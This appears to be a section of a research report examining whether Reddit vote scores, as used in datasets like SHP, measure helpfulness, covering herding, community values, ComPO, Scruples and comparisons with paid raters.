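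Filtering also can't undo the feedback loop between votes and page position, so some of the pairs with the largest score gaps will still have the wrong label. Raising the threshold discards many pairs, which weakens the main argument for using votes.

Reddit could reduce herding by hiding scores until after people vote. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Wu and Huberman that compared two rating sites, one of which did this. People's opinions followed regular patterns when earlier ratings were hidden, but were either neutral or moved towards a polarized consensus when those ratings were visible. Hiding scores wouldn't be enough on Reddit, though, because a comment's place on the page also reveals how people have voted.

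Glenski and colleagues therefore suggest partly randomizing the order as well. This would make votes more informative, but readers would see more weak posts, which is presumably why websites don't do it. Only Reddit can make either change, and neither would correct the votes already in SHP.

Researchers could also try to estimate how much attention each comment received and correct its score accordingly. Stoddard's method does this for posts, but it needs scores and positions recorded every few minutes, while SHP has only one final score per comment. New records like these will be harder to collect once Reddit closes its public data interface.

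*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer approach, ImplicitRM, that tries to work without such a record. It is designed for signals such as whether a user copies a chatbot's answer. Copying suggests that the user liked the answer, but not copying doesn't necessarily mean they disliked it. People often copy good factual answers, for example, but rarely copy good replies in casual conversation.

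ImplicitRM trains two estimators together. One estimates the probability that a user likes a response, $y$, and the other estimates the probability that the user would act on their opinion, $t$. If the user does nothing, the probability that they liked the response anyway is

$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1 - yt}$$

Suppose $y$ is 0.6. If people rarely copy this kind of response even when they like it ($t = 0.1$), silence lowers the probability of liking only slightly, to 57%. If they nearly always copy what they like ($t = 0.9$), silence lowers it to 13%. Training then treats a response that wasn't copied as partly liked and partly disliked, in those proportions, instead of counting it as a rejection.

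The team tested this on three datasets with known ratings. They simulated users who acted on only some of their preferences, hid the remaining ratings during training, and measured how well each method recovered the real ones. On safety ratings, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in the test ratings, compared with 75% for the best existing method and 55% for treating silence as dislike. On helpfulness ratings, ImplicitRM explained only 31%, which was still the best result.

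Those results are encouraging for chatbot logs, but the study didn't use Reddit votes. A company that runs a chatbot knows which responses a user saw, while Reddit's data doesn't show who read a comment without voting on it. The method also relies on estimating both probabilities correctly, and a dataset of final scores has much less information for doing that than a log of individual users.

Herding is a more basic obstacle because ImplicitRM assumes that all observed positive feedback reflects a real preference. The experiments with random votes show that this isn't always true of upvotes. If somebody upvotes a comment partly because it already has 500 points, ImplicitRM would still count that vote as evidence that they liked it.

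## Is what a community upvotes the same as what is helpful?

People approve of comments for many reasons, and helpfulness is only one of them. If Reddit hid every score until after people had voted and showed every comment to the same number of readers, scores would be a good measure of a community's approval, but they still wouldn't measure helpfulness alone. Stanford intends SHP's labels to reflect which of two answers is more helpful, although nobody asked the voters to judge that.

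### Helpful, accurate, funny or agreeable

A helpful answer gets the asker closer to what they wanted. In the raspberry thread, the comment about Pectinex does this, even though the commenter wrote that the enzyme breaks down cellulose when it mainly breaks down pectin. That mistake wouldn't stop anyone from trying the enzyme, but a similar mistake about a drug dose or a court deadline could do harm. Stanford warns that the preferred answer in SHP isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments don't cite a source.

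Comments can also get upvotes for being funny, even when nobody needs help. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from r/Android. Somebody remarked sarcastically that a phone looked like Google's Pixel 6, and a reply signed "Tim Google" scored higher than 95% of the subreddit's comments.

Other votes express agreement. *I run the world's largest historical outreach project* (Gilbert, 2020) describes an earlier study of two subreddits that promoted political candidates. Users there upvoted posts and comments that confirmed what most of them already believed.

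### What do popular comments have in common?

Goyal and colleagues collected 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, with 100 per subreddit for each year, 2016 and 2022. They showed GPT-4o each comment with the one it replied to and asked for up to three keywords to explain the upvotes. They merged similar keywords into 64 "values" for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

GPT-4o labelled 48% of the comments relatable and 42% humorous. Humour was among the values of every subreddit in 2016, and of every one except r/legaladvice in 2022. "Helpful" was less widespread, appearing in 20 to 60 subreddits each year, and "accuracy" reached that range only in 2022.

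Two people checked the keywords for 160 comments and found that 77% of the keywords applied. The bigger problem is that GPT-4o was given only popular comments. If 42% of all Reddit comments were jokes, 42% of the popular ones would be jokes even if voters didn't care about humour. The comments were also replies to other comments, while SHP uses direct answers to a post, and jokes are probably rarer among those.

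A separate test did include less popular comments. For each subreddit and year, the researchers took up to 2,500 comments from the top 5% by score and as many from the bottom 70%. Existing language models rated how polite, supportive and agreeable each comment was, and the researchers merged these into a combined rating. They then calculated an odds ratio, the factor by which a comment's odds of being in the top group change when its combined rating rises by one unit, which is a large part of the rating's range.

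In most subreddits with a statistically significant result, friendlier comments were less likely to be popular. The ratio was below 1 in 76% of these subreddits in 2016 and 82% in 2022. But friendly comments did much better in r/aww, r/pokemongo and r/science in 2016, and in r/photoshopbattles in 2022, where the ratio was above 5.

This doesn't mean that voters dislike agreement, because the ratings measure agreement expressed in the comment. A reply that harshly criticizes an unpopular opinion would get a low rating even if most of the subreddit agreed with the reply. The test also didn't correct for when people posted their comments.

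### What earns a post its votes?

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) tried to isolate the effect of a post's wording. They started with 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020, of which about 813,000 were candidates for matching. They compared posts in the top quarter of their subreddit for the month with posts from the same subreddit and day in the bottom half. They also matched posts by the author's previous scores, posting rate, account age and other factors.

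| Feature of the post | Odds ratio for a high score |
|---|---|
| Broad discussion prompt instead of a narrow request for help | 1.43 |
| Easier to read | 1.40 |
| More comparisons, such as "greater" or "best" | 1.03 |
| More tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.97 |
| More toxic language | 0.95 |
| Author's account is under 90 days old | 0.94 |
| Larger share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 |

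Each ratio, except the one for new accounts, is for an increase of one standard deviation. If a post starts with a 25% chance of reaching the top quarter, a ratio of 1.43 raises that to about 32%, and a ratio of 0.71 lowers it to about 19%. These are causal estimates only if the matching removed every other important difference, and the study didn't measure some likely differences, such as attached pictures.

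The results are about posts, so they don't show which answers get the most votes. They do suggest which questions end up in a dataset like SHP, whose builders started from each subreddit's highest-scoring posts. Voters tend to pass over narrow requests for help, which are probably a large part of what people bring to a chatbot. The researchers similarly argue that a user who needs technical help may have to write in the style that earns fewer votes, so a post optimized for upvotes isn't necessarily the most useful to its author.

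Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between what a community upvotes and what is helpful. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reports that users who received positive feedback went on to write "higher quality" posts than similar users who hadn't. The main evidence is that their later posts scored 57% higher. Moderators also removed slightly fewer of them, so the posts may well have been better. But the higher scores could equally mean that these users had learned what people in their subreddit like.

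Subreddits differ in what they upvote. In the 2026 study, a single model predicting high scores across all 100 subreddits reached an AUC of 0.654. Separate models for each subreddit averaged 0.726, and their advantage was greatest in communities with a distinctive way of writing.

### When moderators check the answers

r/AskHistorians relies on more than votes to keep its answers accurate. According to *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023), its founder favoured a hands-off approach, and early members got into the habit of writing thorough answers. As the subreddit grew, social norms were no longer enough to maintain that standard. It is now well known for strict moderation, and members can earn a label beside their username by giving evidence of their expertise.

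Most voters on r/AskHistorians are not experts. In a 2016 census of 3,893 subscribers, described by Gilbert, only 20% had a history degree or were studying for one. The others could tell whether an answer was clear and interesting, but many would have had trouble checking its claims. A high score there means that readers liked an answer the moderators had allowed to stay. In a subreddit with looser rules, the same score is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

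Votes on r/AskHistorians also reflect which topics people enjoy. An article from the American Historical Association raises the concern that voting favours popular topics and may discourage people from asking questions with unpopular answers. It includes the remark that the subreddit probably has "the largest collection of random information about Hitler on the Internet." Topic popularity affects which questions get into a dataset more than which answer in a pair gets more votes, because both answers respond to the same question.

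Communities differ in how much their voters care about accuracy. RealKM's *Brain power* (2025) summarizes a study that found that users of r/science and r/technology regularly downvoted low-quality content, while users of r/TooAfraidToAsk were more inclined to upvote controversial or low-credibility content.

### When the poster asks for an argument

About 11% of SHP's pairs come from r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Disagreement is helpful there because the poster asked for it. Stanford also expanded the abbreviation "CMV" in the posts to "Change my view that", which makes the request explicit in the training data.

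Votes are still an indirect measure of whether a reply helped. Readers who already disagree with the poster may upvote the reply that best expresses their own view, even if it wouldn't persuade anyone else. The subreddit has a more direct signal, since users award a Δ to a comment that changed their mind. One of the popular comments that Goyal and colleagues collected thanks someone for their perspective and ends with a Δ. SHP doesn't record these awards, and its filters remove the replies in which posters say what persuaded them.

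### What wins on r/askacademia?

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, measured which features of an answer go with winning. For Reddit votes, they used the r/askacademia pairs in SHP-2. They calculated a score for each feature, or factor:

$$\text{factor score} = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer has more of the feature, $D$ is the number in which it has less, and $T$ is the number of ties. Without ties, a factor score of 0.25 means the answer with more of the feature won 62.5% of the time.

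The researchers also tested several language models as judges, by having them choose between the two Reddit comments, and as writers, by having each produce five answers meant to deserve grades from 1 to 5. They treated the higher-graded answers as the ones the model preferred.

| Factor | Reddit votes | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the main question | 0.248 | 0.190 | 0.552 |
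| Share of facts that add helpful information | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.899 |
| Number of facts | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
| Length | 0.151 | 0.072 | 0.964 |
| Coherence | 0.113 | 0.068 | 0.732 |
| Share of possibly misleading statements | 0.089 | 0.036 | −0.131 |

The factor most closely associated with votes was whether a comment answered the question. That is encouraging for SHP, though the association is modest. Length mattered less to the voters, and the longer comment won only about 58% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote the answers, the one meant for the higher grade was almost always longer. (GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may behave differently.)

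The last row is more worrying, because comments with more possibly misleading statements won slightly more often. But GPT-4o did the labelling here too, and it was right only about 70% of the time in a check of individual statements. Its errors were mostly false alarms. Its instructions also counted assumptions about the user and any medical, legal or financial advice as potentially misleading, so the result may only mean that voters liked direct advice.

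### Whose preference is it?

A reward model trained on SHP combines the tastes of 18 communities. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) instead wanted a model to learn the differences between communities. They built ComPRed, a dataset with 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits, and chose subreddits that had similar topics but different norms or values. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History doesn't. Kumar and colleagues used SHP's timestamp rule, required a score ratio of at least 2 and took no more than five pairs from each thread.

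They trained two kinds of reward model on these pairs. One was given only the question and an answer, while the other was also given the subreddit's name. They then applied the same idea to language models with ComPO, a method that puts the subreddit's name before the question during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 predicted that ComPO's answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit than an answer from a DPO model trained without the names.

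| Group | Subreddits | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | ComPO's win rate over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| History | 5 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% |
| Finance | 11 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% |
| Politics | 63 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% |

Including the subreddit's name improved reward accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. This may be because subreddits within a group mostly like the same things, or because the question often reveals the subreddit. Kumar and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in the language model results, where the name helped less when a classifier could confidently guess the subreddit from the question. The dataset can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't show how two communities would vote on the same pair of comments.

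ComPO learned something about individual communities. When the researchers gave it the name of a random subreddit from the same group, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with those it wrote when given the correct name.

People also compared the two models' answers to about 30 questions for each of eight subreddits. They preferred ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and the ordinary DPO model's 37.1%, with ties making up the rest. The largest difference was on r/Conservative, 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history were mixed. Part of the overall advantage may come from fluency, since 18.8% of the DPO model's answers were marked as gibberish by at least one annotator, compared with 14.2% of ComPO's.

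Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they looked for people with similar characteristics. They asked these annotators to predict which answer would get more upvotes there, not to choose the one they preferred. The result is evidence that ComPO can imitate a community's taste as outsiders and occasional visitors understand it, but not that members would find the answers more useful.

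### How a score hides a split

Naming the subreddit still treats each community as if it had a single opinion. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which they couldn't avoid because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes.

Suppose 100 people vote in a thread about a divisive question, 60 from one camp and 40 from the other. Comment A takes the majority's side and gets 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes. Comment B explains both positions and gets 25 upvotes and no downvotes. Comment C takes the minority's side and gets 40 upvotes and 60 downvotes. Reddit automatically adds an upvote from each commenter, so the scores are 21 for A, 26 for B and −19 for C.

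A dataset builder comparing A and B would label B as the preferred comment, although more than twice as many people upvoted A. If the camps had been split 65 to 35, A would have scored 31 and been labeled the preferred comment instead. That would require only five of the 100 voters to come from the other camp, with nobody changing their mind. Comment C, which 40% of the voters liked, would be left out of the training pairs because SHP requires a score of at least 2.

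### Counting people instead of votes

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with an abbreviation, such as YTA if they blame the poster or NTA if they blame somebody else. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) used these replies to build a dataset that keeps their disagreements. They counted each top-level comment's verdict once, regardless of the comment's score, and collected 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 stories.

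In one story, the poster said "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and shut the door. In all seven verdicts, commenters said the poster wasn't in the wrong. Commenters disagreed about many other stories, and Lourie and colleagues wanted a model to predict how they would split. When an ordinary classifier outputs 50%, half of the community may blame the poster, or everyone may agree but the model can't tell which way.

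To separate these cases, they had the model output a positive number $\alpha_j$ for each possible verdict $j$. The predicted share of people who would give that verdict is

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

and the size of the total shows how sure the model is about the shares. With two possible verdicts, outputs of 50 and 50 mean that the model confidently expects a nearly even split. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.1 also give a prediction of 50%, but they mean that it expects near-unanimity in one direction or the other.

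Scruples has its own weaknesses. Half of the stories have eight verdicts or fewer, and even if a community were evenly divided, about 29% of samples of eight verdicts would split 6 to 2 or more unevenly. Commenters can also read earlier verdicts before writing their own, so herding is still possible. The method also requires a community whose members customarily state verdicts in a standard form, which those in r/AskCulinary, for example, don't do.

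### Are paid raters any better?

Paid ratings have many of the same faults as votes. Raters often disagree with one another, as they did over TL;DR summaries, and a single paid label can hide that disagreement just as a net vote score does. In the human evaluation of ComPO, agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure may overstate agreement, because when more than three people had judged a subreddit's answers, Kumar and colleagues kept the three who agreed most.

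Paid labels also partly reflect what the developer asked for. For example, the raters who compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's weren't told to reward originality. Reddit's voters chose to read about the subject, and some of them know a lot about it.

Paid raters can favour length more than voters do. Oh and colleagues calculated a factor score for length of 0.257 for the TL;DR raters and 0.151 for the voters on r/askacademia, which means the longer summary won about 63% of the time and the longer comment about 58%. But the score was only 0.092 for the paid comparisons in WebGPT, where the instructions gave the most weight to avoiding unsupported claims. Those raters also tended to reject answers with claims that didn't match the sources, a factor that scored −0.139. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but instructions seem to affect what raters reward.

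Votes are better compared with a particular set of rater instructions than with an ideal judge. If the instructions are vague and each pair gets a single rater, votes from a well-chosen subreddit could be about as good as the raters' labels. Detailed instructions are more valuable when accuracy matters, because a developer can require raters to check claims and can revise the instructions if raters reward the wrong thing. With votes, the developer can only filter the pairs or choose different subreddits.
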